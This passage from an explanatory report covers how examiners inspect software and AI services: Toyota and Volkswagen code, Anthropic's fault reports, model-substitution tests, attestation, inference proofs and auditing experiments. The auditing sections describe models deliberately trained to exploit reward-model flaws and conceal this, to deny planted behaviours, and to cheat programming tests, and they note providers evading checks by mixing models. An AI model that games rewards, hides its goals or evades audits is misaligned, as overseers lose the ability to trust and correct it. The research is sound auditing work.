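The teams also judged the code's quality by different measures. NASA calculated that Coverity issued 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, and regarded a rate near or below one as a sign of a well-managed process. Barr counted 67 functions that were too complex to test, according to a common measure of complexity, and called the code's quality unreasonable. Koopman told the jury that every 30 breaches of the MISRA rules predict about one major bug and three minor ones. By that rule, NASA's count of breaches implies around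 240 major bugs and Barr's around 2,700 for the same code. These figures may help an examiner decide where to look, but they cannot show whether a particular bug opened a throttle.

Finally, the two teams were looking for different things. NASA looked for a defect that could open the throttle by itself and that matched physical evidence or complaints, and did not find one. Barr assumed that bugs and hardware faults would eventually corrupt memory, and asked whether the design would keep the driver safe when they did. Both teams could be right, because the software might contain no single defect that reliably opens the throttle and still have too little protection against rare ones.

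### Volkswagen's emissions software

Investigators knew about Volkswagen's misbehaviour before anyone outside the industry had studied the code. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, even though both models had passed laboratory tests. Regulators pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted that its software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran.

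Moritz Contag and colleagues worked out the details in a 2017 paper, *How They Did It*. They analysed the firmware, the compiled program inside the engine controller, without having the source code. They also used internal "function sheets" from Bosch, which made the controller. The sheets describe what each function does and name its variables, and copies had circulated among people who modify car engines.

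The sheets presented the relevant function as a way of controlling engine noise. Part of it compared stored curves with the distance a car had travelled since starting. While a drive stayed close to one of the curves, the engine could run in its cleaner mode. The code for this check is unremarkable, and its purpose became clear only when Contag and colleagues compared the curves with official emissions test schedules and found that they matched. Once they knew what to look for, they wrote a tool to search for it automatically and ran it on about 900 firmware images. They found a possible cheating function in more than 400.

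### New Jersey's breathalyser

In *State v. Chun*, drivers accused of drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing device made by Draeger. In 2007, the state's Supreme Court ordered a review of the device's source code. Base One Technologies examined it for the defendants, and SysTest Labs examined it for Draeger. Base One criticised how the program was written and reported thousands of potential errors from an automated checker, while SysTest's review was much more favourable.

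In its March 2008 decision, the court considered untidy code separately from wrong readings. It held that the device was reliable enough for its results to be used as evidence, with conditions. But one fault, a buffer overflow (the program storing more data than it had reserved space for), could make the final result wrong when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered that the software be corrected and provided a way to recalculate affected results.

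The judges had an advantage over the jury in Oklahoma because the device's result could be checked by hand. The device printed the individual measurements, and the rule for combining them was known, so a person could work out the right answer and compare it with the printed result. Nobody could do that for Bookout's throttle, because the car had kept no record of what the software was doing before the crash.

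### Time and documents

Toyota's program would fit on a cheap memory card, yet Barr's team had access to it for about 18 months before the trial. NASA had at most a third of that time, but it had a great deal of help. NASA describes working days from 8 am to 7 pm with four regular meetings, more than 100 formal requests for information, and specialists who flew in from Japan for a week or two at a time. Each evening, Toyota's staff in California sent new questions to colleagues in Japan, who could work on them overnight.

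Automated tools saved less time than NASA had hoped. The engineers used one to try to calculate the longest time that each task in a sample could take, but it could not complete any of them without manual help. The tool also lacked an exact model of the processor, whose details Toyota treated as a trade secret, so the engineers substituted a similar chip and allowed for an error of up to 20%.

Good documents shortened the work. The function sheets gave Contag and colleagues names and purposes that a compiled program does not contain, and NASA's engineers built their first models from Toyota's documents and conversations with its staff. Examiners can also compare the code with the documents. NASA found that Toyota's programmers had frequently broken some of the company's own coding rules. Toyota had estimated for NASA that it followed about half of the MISRA rules, but according to Barr, only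 11 of them appeared in Toyota's standard. AI developers now have documentation duties too.

A list of known faults can be just as useful, because examiners can use it to decide where to start. NASA used owners' complaints this way. Most described an acceleration that lasted from seconds to minutes, left no fault code and did not recur, so the engineers searched for faults that could produce this pattern. The complaints were an imperfect guide, since their number rose after publicity. An internal record of bugs would have been more precise, but Barr said that Toyota had no bug-tracking system.

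### Working in a secure room

In both Toyota reviews, the examiners had to work where the code was kept. NASA's team worked in offices that Toyota controlled, one of them at a law firm, and used computers that Toyota supplied. The team had agreed not to take away any code or design documents. It also had its own secrets to protect, so it encrypted its analysis tools and intermediate results on Toyota's machines.

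The rules for Barr's room in Maryland were stricter. Safety Research & Strategies describes five cubicles in a space the size of a hotel room, with guards who made sure nobody wore a belt or watch or carried paper in or out.

These arrangements allowed Toyota to open its code to critics without publishing it, and both teams still found serious weaknesses. The restrictions mostly affected everyone else. NASA's published appendix has redacted text, and a key diagram uses disguised function names. Barr doubted that anyone could find his 800-page report outside the court system. When the specialist reviewed his causal claim in 2016, only the testimony and slides were available, and they still used the pseudonym "Task X". Outsiders can check the reasoning in such a case, but they have to trust the examiners' account of what the code contains.

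### Who hires the expert

An expert witness gives a court an opinion on a technical subject, and in US civil cases one of the parties usually chooses and pays the witness. Toyota's own experts, from the engineering firm Exponent, also analysed the source code. In New Jersey, the two software firms' assessments likewise favoured the sides that had hired them.

Payment may influence an expert's opinion without making the underlying facts wrong. An opposing expert with access to the same code can challenge a claim that a variable has no back-up copy, or repeat a stack calculation. Barr's table of task deaths combined results from Toyota's expert with results from a tester on his own side. Barr also told the jury that Toyota's expert had not rebutted most of his chapters, though that is one side's account of the other. The opinion about what happened on the road in 2007 is harder to check, and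 the plaintiffs needed it to win.

NASA had no client who needed a particular answer, but it relied on Toyota for some of its most important facts and had limited time to check them. The plaintiffs had a reason to doubt Toyota's statements and could question its staff under oath. In a May 2012 deposition, a Toyota witness named Ishii confirmed that the company did not receive the monitor chip's source code from its supplier and would not have done a design review of that software. NASA had not examined that code during months of cooperative meetings.

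## Fault reports and outside measurements of running AI systems

The Camry kept no record of what its software was doing, so Toyota's examiners had to argue mostly from the code. AI companies run their models on their own servers and can investigate a fault while it is still happening. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such faults, one in 2025 and one in 2026, and neither was caused by the model weights.

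### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not start investigating until late August. It found three separate faults.

One of the faults, in routing, began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some people got poor answers repeatedly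 while others noticed nothing. Among customers who reached the model through other companies' cloud services, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault corrupted the output. On August 25, engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic removed the configuration on September 2.

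The third fault was in the compiler, and it had been there for months before it did any visible harm.

### How the most likely word disappeared

Computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Anthropic uses a 16-bit format, bf16, for word probabilities, which is accurate to two or three decimal digits. The XLA compiler sometimes uses a 32-bit format instead, accurate to about seven digits, because this part of the TPU works natively in 32 bits. The setting that allows this conversion is on by default.

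The conversion makes individual results more accurate, but it causes trouble when two steps that have to agree use different formats. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

1. The best candidate for the next word has a probability of 0.3015.
2. One step looks for the highest probability, using 32 bits, and finds 0.3015.
3. Another step holds the same probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available value is 0.3008.
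4. The software keeps only words that reach the highest probability. Since 0.3008 is less than 0.3015, it throws away the best word.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word when the "temperature" was zero. The temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the software should always choose the most likely one. The engineers installed a workaround.

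In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch itself, and took out the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. The software used an approximate search to find the most likely words quickly, and this search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely words. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

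This fault was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there anyway as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits.

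### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries the change on a small group of users. The benchmarks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in a test score. At the routing fault's initial rate, about eight questions in a 1,000-question benchmark would have reached the wrong servers. Failing all eight would have lowered the score by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the normal chance variation for a model that gets 80% right. Anthropic was also not running its quality tests continuously on the live service, the only place the routing fault existed.

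Privacy rules also slowed the engineers. The rules limit their access to users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not read the answers people were complaining about. An outside examiner would probably face the same restriction.

Each of the three kinds of chip that run Claude needs its own optimisations. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to describe random deterioration with no single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary change made to the traffic that day.

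### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a second episode, this time caused by three changes to the harness of its coding tool. The changes also affected two related products. The company ruled out the software that runs the model as a cause, and customers who called the model directly through the API (the interface for other companies' programs) were not affected.

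On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model would be slightly less intelligent but much faster at medium effort, and a message in the product explained the change. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

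On March 26, engineers tried to make resuming old sessions cheaper. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions that staff tried. Finding the cause took more than a week.

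On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, scores on one test dropped 3% for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Users had some evidence of their own, because Claude Code leaves session files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 of these files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. The symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although its report does not confirm all her claims. InfoQ also quotes a user who objected that Anthropic had changed the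 system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark scores obtained with an older version.

An inspector who had only the weights would have run them on other servers with other software, and would probably have found nothing wrong in any of the six cases:

| Fault | What the inspector's own copy would show | Where the fault was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | A normal model | Routing logs |
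| Corrupted output, 2025 | A normal model, on any server without the faulty configuration | Server configuration; answers from the live service |
| Approximate search, 2025 | A normal model, unless the inspector used the same search on a TPU | The sampling code, run on TPUs with realistic batch sizes |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | A model that works at either setting, with no sign of which one users get | Harness settings |
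| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | A normal model, if the inspector supplies the whole conversation | The requests that the harness sends after an idle hour |
| Length limit, 2026 | A normal model, if the inspector does not use the new prompt | The system prompt, tested with and without the instruction |

Black-box access to the API would not have exposed the 2026 faults either, since they affected only the products built on it. An examiner who wants to know what Claude Code users experience has to test Claude Code, preferably the version the public uses. Anthropic likewise said it would get more of its staff to use the public version.

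### Why identical requests get different answers

Language models often give different outputs for the same request, even when nothing is wrong and the temperature is zero. This makes it harder to check a service by sending it the same request twice or by comparing its output with that of a trusted copy of the model.

The reason is rounding. In ordinary arithmetic the order of addition makes no difference, but in floating-point arithmetic it can. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of research by the US company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example:

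(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer rounds away 0.1 because it is too small relative to 10^20. The effect also occurs with numbers of similar size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) uses 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In bf16, adding them in that order gives about 0.2002. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first, and then −0.1, gives about 0.2012, because the computer rounds the intermediate sum.

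In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, argued that a language model's answers to the same prompt vary because the load on the server varies. The model computes very long sums, which chips split into pieces for speed. A busy server puts more requests into each batch, and the software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people had assumed that the answers varied because the pieces finished in an unpredictable order, but He and colleagues argued that this rarely matters in practice.

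The resulting errors are tiny, but if two candidate words are almost equally likely, an error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. In an experiment cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), He and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. When they used code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all the outputs were identical.

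Making answers repeatable slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35% with its version of the code for repeatable inference, compared with 61.5% for the original from Thinking Machines. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes to generate text at full speed, check it under fixed conditions, and go back to the point of disagreement if the check fails. Most of the slowdown then falls only on requests that need repeatable answers. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the batch size and the way the hardware divides the work, but it still describes current serving systems as not reproducible.

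*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability of large models a tractable engineering problem, and the experiments support this. However, Karvonen and colleagues point out that outputs match only while the model, software and chip type stay the same. Outsiders who test a commercial service rarely control all three, so they have to use statistics.

### Testing which model a service runs

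Many companies sell access to models that others developed. They can save money by secretly using a smaller model, or by quantizing the right one, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test for such changes that needs nothing but text. The examiner sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and computes

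D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character, and E is the average over all pairs. Suppose that two replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but a reply from the service and one from the trusted copy agree at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the examiner computes it many times for two sets of replies that both come from the trusted copy.

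With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between different families of models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One service was about as far from the genuine Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The company may have swapped the model, but different sampling settings could also cause a large difference.

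Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked how a dishonest company could evade such checks. Mixing worked well. When only 20% of replies came from a quantized model, the equality test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, no more than for an honest service. Other methods did no better against quantization:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In earlier work, a similar classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.
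- Models asked about themselves usually knew their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A line in the system prompt could also make many of them claim a false identity.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version 77.84%. A company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

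Comparing the probabilities of individual words was much more sensitive, but many services do not reveal those probabilities, and the examiner needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and its partners have one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) improves on earlier statistical tests. For each prompt, its test ranks one reply from the service among many, typically 100, from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test still cannot reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

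The method in *DiFR* removes most of the randomness. The service and the examiner agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random draws. The examiner then feeds the service's reply through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen each word with the same draws. More than 98% of words match when the service is honest. When a word doesn't match, the examiner measures how far it was from being the copy's choice. Rounding produces mostly small gaps, while a wrong model produces larger ones.

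In tests on three open models, this method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes took a few thousand tokens, and the basic method missed some of them on one model when the honest services used different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug, somewhat similar to Anthropic's faults, that ignored the model's probabilities for 1% of words, and they could usually detect it. Because the method requires the model's weights, it suits developers who want to monitor their own services and customers who rent open models.

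Buyers have the most reason to worry about closed models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at lower prices or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them.

The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services in detail. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to specially designed prompts with the replies of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models were more likely than the official ones to produce harmful text and others were less likely, so a safety study that used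 them could overstate or understate the official models' safety.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a low score shows that a service doesn't reproduce the official model, but not why. A fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't prove substitution or show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A service that passes the test may also switch models later.

### Attestation

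All these tests try to infer the model from its answers. Attestation provides more direct evidence, because the hardware itself signs a statement of what it has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
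2. When the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The software can compute one for the model's weights too.
3. A customer sends a new random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key.
5. The customer's software checks the signature against the certificate, and compares the hashes with published ones for the expected software and weights.
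6. If everything matches, the customer sends the request in encrypted form, so that only the protected area can read it.

The same mechanism can protect both the customer's data and the developer's weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers verified as trustworthy can decrypt the data.

Attestation adds little computing overhead. Cai and colleagues served a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced 943 tokens per second and the unprotected one 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%.

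The rest is harder to arrange. The hashes are useful only if outsiders know which software they belong to, so Cai and colleagues conclude that the serving software would have to be open source. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers also have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Song adds that the existing approach does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which run much of Claude's traffic.

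Attestation would probably not have prevented Anthropic's faults, because the company installed each faulty version itself and would have published its hash as genuine. But a signed record of which version answered each request could have helped engineers match the complaints to the changes.

### Examining the chips

Attestation can show that a chip is genuine, but not that it calculates correctly. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for an examiner to inspect individually, so examiners run the same calculation on different hardware and compare the results. Anthropic's engineers confirmed the fault in the approximate search with a short program that gave wrong answers on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors.

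Such comparisons have to allow for harmless rounding differences, and the right allowance isn't always obvious. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same models on two generations of Nvidia chips and with two software packages. For one model, changing the software package altered the output about as much as deliberately storing some of the model's working memory at lower precision. They left the user to decide whether a difference that large is acceptable. Hardware protections can also fail, especially when an attacker has physical access to the machine.

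### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show a customer that a particular model produced a reply, even if the customer does not trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve, in November, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the company has released its code. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights, which it cannot later match to different weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply from the request. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

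Checking can take much less work than repeating the calculation. A classic method for matrices illustrates why. Suppose a provider claims that the product of two large grids of numbers, A and B, is C. Instead of multiplying A by B, the customer picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a grid by a list takes far fewer steps than multiplying two grids. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion when p is about two billion. The customer can repeat the check with a new r. Modern proof systems are more elaborate because they must also cover the steps between multiplications and avoid making the customer read all the numbers.

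This is slow and expensive for the provider. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, and Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single chip. This costs about 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens, on top of the cost of running the model.

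Solberg and Song give these figures for the two systems:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
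| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB | About 135 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two proving times are not directly comparable because the systems used different hardware and baselines. Sable is meant for open models because its proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve's designers proved their protocol secure in the proof-checking language Lean, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

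Both systems also have to replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules, because a proof needs exact equations and floating-point results vary with the order of addition. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original on the most likely next word at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a company serves the ordinary version but runs the proof on the whole-number version, the proof doesn't cover the outputs its customers received.

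Song proposes keeping the ordinary model and proving only a random sample of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. If at least half of the work in some category is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is at most 2^−105. Even a provider that tries 2^64 times to get a lucky sample would then have a chance of only about 2^−41. The weakness is that, at the default threshold of one half, a provider can skip or fake just under half of the work every time and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and each proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computing. So far, Song has produced such proofs only for small models.

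Proofs also leave out much of what surrounds the model. FlashProve does not check the model's random choice of words and accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Song's design covers hidden system prompts, but not whether a web page or tool gave the model true information.

An examiner who has tested a set of weights for safety can later use attestation or a proof to confirm that the service people use still runs them. Neither method can show that the model is safe, because if someone had trained it to behave badly on a secret signal, its hashes would still match and every proof would still be valid.

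## Experiments on how much access an examiner needs

An examiner who has the right weights still has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with them. Having the weights may not help, since nobody can read them as instructions, and questioning the finished product is much cheaper. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the weights help by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents with different tools to find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can score the examiners, which nobody can do in a real audit.

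### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box tests, in which examiners see only a model's answers to their questions, are not enough. Examiners cannot try every input, so they must guess which ones matter. As a result, these tests cannot reliably find failures outside the usual test sets, such as backdoors, which are behaviours triggered only by a secret signal. The results also depend on who wrote the questions. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

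With white-box access, an examiner can use gradients to search for failures. A gradient shows how much a small change in each input number would raise or lower a chosen output, so the examiner can move step by step towards a harmful answer instead of trying changes blindly. The examiner can also study activations, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability appears. With outside-the-box access, the examiner can trace a fault to the training data or use the developer's test results to decide where to look.

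Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied on a draft of the EU's AI Act. It argued that other methods, such as auditing inputs and outputs, would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated. But their own argument is mostly about which techniques each kind of access makes possible, and an examiner can use a powerful technique and still find nothing.

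Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for describing how much access an examiner has. It covers what the examiner can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. The three levels are cumulative:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics in the training data; list of safety measures | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
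| AL2 | Further training on the examiner's data; word probabilities; sampling settings; filter responses | Sampling parameters; methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

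In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies and AL3 experimental. They argue that one dimension of access does not appear to substitute for another. For example, a backdoor may stay very hard to find from outside even if the examiner has the full training data. But they allow some trade-offs. Word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because they give a precise estimate from fewer samples.

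### Tools for reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that an examiner trains on a model's activations to answer one question, such as whether a reply is a lie. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The output is one score, and a high s means "probably a lie". To train a probe, the examiner needs examples with known answers. A probe for lies gives no information about anything else.

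A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features" from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), with h ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here z holds the strength of every feature. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of h and penalises having many features active at once, so only a few are active for each token. The features start without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common.

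Circuit tracing goes further by trying to show how features produce an answer. Researchers replace parts of the network with transcoders, which imitate the network's computation using sparse features. They then draw a graph of the features that contributed to one output. To test the graph, they suppress a feature in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) write in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that an examiner can use sparse autoencoders with access to individual layers but needs more comprehensive access for circuit methods.

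None of these tools covers a whole model. Tlaie and Farrell note that sparse autoencoders have worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Anthropic's researchers reported that year that their autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations at one layer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another 2024 model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph explained only one response.

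*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a far better result under favourable conditions. The experimenters planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. They trained autoencoders on transcripts that showed the behaviour and ranked the features by how much more active they were in those transcripts than in ordinary text. The top features responded to passages that named the dessert, and suppressing such features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. However, the method relied on transcripts of the model already misbehaving, which an examiner may not have.

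### The 2025 auditing game

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test of human examiners. They trained a language model to produce whatever it expected to score highly with reward models, which are programs that grade replies during training. Its training included invented documents describing about 50 flaws in these programs, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit the flaws, including some it had never practised, and to conceal this when asked about it. Four teams who knew none of this then tried to find what was wrong with it.

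Three teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to access to the weights and training data, and reports that the team limited to an API failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, indirect questioning and searches of the training data.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a small sample. The losing team also had neither the weights nor the training data, so the game can't show whether it needed one, the other or both. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had AI agents replay the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, were both key to winning. But the training data contained documents that described the planted objective,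 and there might be no such documents if a real model picked up a bad habit by accident.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it. One form of indirect questioning asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the original game, this revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and a similar method did so in 11.4%. Neither worked on the new version once it had learned to hide its objective. One autoencoder feature became active whenever the model exploited a flaw, but it also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer.

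### AuditBench

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the examiner and created 56 models for it to examine. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or arguing against AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

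The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was examining and, in most tests, use one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text, without the chat format), with a helper | 58.0% |
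| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The "helper" is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts, so that the agent does not have to think of them.

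White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

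These results lend some support to Google's 2021 position, but with qualifications. Text completion and forced openings count as black-box tools because they use only text, but a company that sells a chatbot doesn't have to offer them to its customers. Text completion also did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it reached 86.6% in the easiest group. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may just produce another one, so the tool may partly be detecting how the behaviour was planted.

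The agent also made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs where agents had text completion without a helper, they didn't use it. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might get more out of the same tools.

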